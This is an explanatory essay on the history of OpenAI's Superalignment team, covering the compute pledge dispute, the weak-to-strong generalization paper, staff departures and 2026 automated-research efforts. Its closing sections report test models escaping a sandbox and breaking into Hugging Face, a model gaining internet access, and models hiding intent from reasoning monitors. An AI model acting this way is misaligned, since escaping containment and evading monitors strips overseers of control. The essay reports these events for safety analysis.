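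People also argued about whether the compute pledge showed that OpenAI was serious. Ladish called it a strong signal. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He argued that companies already needed better ways to steer their models in order to sell them, so paying for work that would make money anyway proved little. Leike replied that scalable oversight would be commercially useful right away, but that most of the work, such as interpretability and generalization, probably wouldn't be. Habryka was glad to hear it but said he didn't trust OpenAI enough to take Leike's word. The writer David Chapman suggested more cynically that the 20% pledge might be a cheap way to buy off worried employees. Mowshowitz thought even that would be good news, because it would mean employees were worried enough that OpenAI had to respond.

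The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted OpenAI to make a binding promise to abandon capabilities research if it hadn't solved alignment in four years. Without one, he wrote, its talk of safety was "just vacuous PR". Mowshowitz would have welcomed such a promise, but he thought it would also give OpenAI a strong reason to convince itself that it had solved alignment. When Filan asked what would happen if the team missed its goal, Leike said it would have to tell the public, and that what came next would depend on the state of the world. His answer was honest, but it included no commitment to abandon capabilities research.

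Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the goal itself made no sense. Nobody "solves" the safety of jet engines or cars, he wrote, because engineers make them reliable by improving them continually. Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, strongly agreed that there was no single problem to solve once and for all. But she was glad to see someone plan ahead, because AI might progress too fast for people to take it step by step. Engineers made jet engines safe partly by studying the ones that failed, but if a superintelligence got out of control, people might not survive to study what went wrong.

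Many people welcomed the news. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree that this was a good thing. Liron Shapira, a frequent critic of AI companies, called it awesome and said it was more than any competitor was doing, though he also backed Miller's demand.

Bettors on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, put the odds that the team would succeed within four years at about 15%. Leike told Filan that he was 85% confident that some version of the plan would eventually work, up from perhaps 60% a year earlier. Leike's estimate had no deadline, so the two numbers are closer than they look. The market was also thin enough for Mowshowitz to move it a percentage point by betting 25 units of play money against success.

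The market was an odd one to bet on because the team itself would decide whether it had succeeded. Mowshowitz described his bet as partly a vote of confidence in the team's honesty. He thought a real 15% chance of success would be wonderful, especially if the other 85% meant failing openly and learning something. He feared that OpenAI would wrongly believe it had solved the problem and then build a superintelligence.

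## What became of the team, the pledge and the plan, 2023 to 2026

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. It published its main paper in December 2023, and OpenAI disbanded it the following May.

### A weak model teaches a strong one

The team wanted to know how people could supervise models smarter than themselves, but in 2023 it had no such model to experiment on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) therefore had a weak model stand in for people and supervise a strong one.

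The team first trained a small model, the supervisor, on questions with known answers. The supervisor then answered new questions, some of them incorrectly, and the team used its answers to train a much larger model, the student. The team also trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. In the comparison with the widest gap in ability, the supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the student was GPT-4.

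The student might have learned only to copy its supervisor, including its mistakes. The team hoped for better because a large model has already learned a lot about most tasks before this training starts, so the labels only have to indicate which task people want done. The team used the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for a student outperforming its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues measured this as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

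share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or 50% of the gap. A student no better than its supervisor recovers nothing. Even a student that recovers 80% of this gap scores 84%, so it still gets 16% of the questions wrong.

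Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. The best results came from 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share was about 25%. The team raised it to nearly 80% by also rewarding the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. Suppose the supervisor labels the film review "not bad at all" as negative, but the student gives "positive" a fairly high probability. The added reward counteracts the push towards "negative" from ordinary training.

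This works when the student can answer the question more accurately than its supervisor and is trying to do so. It is less reassuring as a way to supervise a model nobody trusts yet, because it lets the model overrule its supervisor.

On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, while students only a little larger than their supervisors could recover more than 40%. The team also used chess to test the chain of systems that Mowshowitz had compared to a game of telephone. It put two models of intermediate size between the first and the last, and each model labelled the puzzles for the next. The final model did better this way than when the smallest model taught it directly. This method helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on the third task.

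That third task was the closest to real alignment work. The student had to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is the job of the second model in RLHF. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training them first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. The team reached 30 to 40% only by also stopping training at the best moment, which it found by checking against correct answers that nobody would have for a superhuman model.

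Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Their paper therefore supported OpenAI's description of the problem more than it supported any solution.

Burns and colleagues also explained why their results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a superhuman student might just imitate human mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at imitating weaker models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. GPT-4 had also probably read human discussions of many of the test questions before the experiment, but a superhuman model will have no superhuman answers to read. Checking is hardest when a student is trying to fool its supervisor, and no student in the experiment was doing that.

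Later theory explains some of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount the two disagree. It also warns that a student trained too long on weak labels will start to fit the errors in those labels.

In July, Leike and Sutskever had written that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. In the paper, they and their co-authors discussed what would convince the team itself, but wrote that they did "not claim to have a complete answer".

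### The board vote and the resignations

On 17 November 2023, a few weeks before the paper came out, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and gave Altman the news. He later testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI cofounder, had brought against the company. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and had been thinking about removing him for at least a year before the vote. He was therefore already thinking about it when he put his name to the Superalignment announcement in July 2023.

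OpenAI's staff rebelled, and Altman was back within days. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing and left the board. Some outlets reported that he kept leading the Superalignment team remotely. But *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said he never came back to work and had no part in directing the team after that month. They said he was the only person on the team with enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its compute.

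Sutskever's departure became official in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his own on 17 May. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind". He said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that its research was getting harder to do. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

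OpenAI described this as folding the researchers into its wider research arm. That had some merit, since safety researchers who work separately can find it hard to influence what the company builds. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by promising rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". That meant concentrating on the models OpenAI was already developing, rather than the future models the team had been set up to work on.

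The staff who had cared most about that problem kept leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. He thought people were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. He started a team there to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which had been much of his agenda at OpenAI. In June, Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence, which said its first product would be a safe superintelligence.

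### How much compute the team got

Kahn's report appeared in Fortune four days after Leike resigned. About six people familiar with the team's work told him the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

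Five of the sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after the board vote, which would fit with the team losing Sutskever. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1 to 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The team would have received four times as much compute under the first reading as under the second. The third would have provided about the same total as the second, but very little until July 2026, more than two years after OpenAI disbanded the team.

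In the summer of 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI about the pledge. Their letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, asked what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its compute to safety research and, if it wasn't, what percentage it did dedicate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI was keeping its promise and that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team. Altman wrote much the same on X on 1 August, as NDTV reported. Neither said how much compute OpenAI had dedicated to safety so far.

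Kwon was right that the announcement hadn't reserved all the compute for the new team. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, while he and Altman now spoke of safety in general. That could include work on the products OpenAI was already selling, which would make the 20% much easier to reach.

In April 2026, The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told them the team got between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Mowshowitz quoted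 these passages in *OpenAI #16* under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake".

Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which came close to confirming David Chapman's cynical guess about the pledge. Altman said his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", a remark Tech Brew highlighted in its summary of the investigation.

The 1 to 2% figure comes from anonymous sources close to the team, some of whom may also have been Kahn's, and it isn't clear which total they were measuring against. OpenAI's compute grew after July 2023, so 1% of a later total would be more than 1% of what it had "secured to date". Even so, the accounts agree with each other and with what Leike wrote when he resigned, and OpenAI could have answered them with its own number. If the pledge meant 5% a year, 1 to 2% would be less than half of what the team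 should have had. The figure is consistent with the pledge only if most of the compute was left to the fourth year, in which case OpenAI can't break its promise until July 2027.

Musk's lawsuit might have produced sworn testimony about how much compute the team received, but none has come to light. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a nonprofit, and Fortune (2026) reported that the judge told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity at the trial. She later accepted the jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

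### Automated researchers in 2026

Work on Leike's central idea continued after his team ended. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the same day Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, published an essay on where this was leading. Willison (2026) called the day "RSI day at OpenAI", after recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems.

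In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI would build the automated researcher and work with it on the alignment problem. This is close to the 2023 plan, but the system is now meant for AI research in general. Mowshowitz had wondered in AI #19 whether Superalignment was a capabilities project in disguise. By 2026 OpenAI was openly pursuing both alignment and capabilities with the same system. Pachocki wrote that the company was directing its research towards self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that he didn't think researchers should collectively speed up the field greatly.

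In November OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that, in October, the agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

According to OpenAI's September figures, which Fortune (2026) reported, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny share of what researchers handed over, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Leike had expected AI to take over the engineering first.

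Two studies from August 2026 tested AI on alignment research. In one, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. In small open models, the agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

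This is the strongest evidence so far that Leike's plan could work, since AI did useful alignment research better than experienced people. But the researchers could measure all ten failures, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved, and try again. Leike's team had worried most about work whose quality people can't measure, and about models that look aligned in every test.

AI had more trouble judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert judges 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

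These results are some evidence against Leike's argument that evaluating work is easier than producing it. They don't refute it, because he was mainly talking about people evaluating AI, and a proposal is harder to judge than a finished experiment. But his plan relied on AI to help with evaluation, through scalable oversight, and to suggest which experiments to run next. If millions of automated researchers can't tell a promising idea from a poor one, people will have to judge the ideas for them, and there aren't nearly enough people to do that.

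### The pauses and the deadline

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped from their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In early August, OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was also moving resources towards safety.

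New monitoring for the riskiest work increased the compute used for that work by about 20%. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. Monitoring might count towards the pledge as Kwon and Altman described it, but it is hard to call it research on aligning superintelligence.

OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI described the incident in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and wrote that its frontier training now ran without a live internet connection.

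Pachocki's essay came out between the two pauses. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He thought the basic difficulty was still generalization, the subject of the Superalignment team's main paper. The models that broke into Hugging Face had followed a rule against manipulating people, but had done other things that clearly went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. He wrote that OpenAI had no satisfactory theory of why models generalize as they do, and probably wouldn't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

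In the meantime OpenAI relied mainly on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. It had avoided training that reasoning directly, so that training would not reward models for hiding anything in it. Pachocki reported that this monitoring was becoming less reliable because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down.

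Leike wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. Superalignment's four-year deadline is July 2027, eight months before the date OpenAI has now set for its automated AI researcher.
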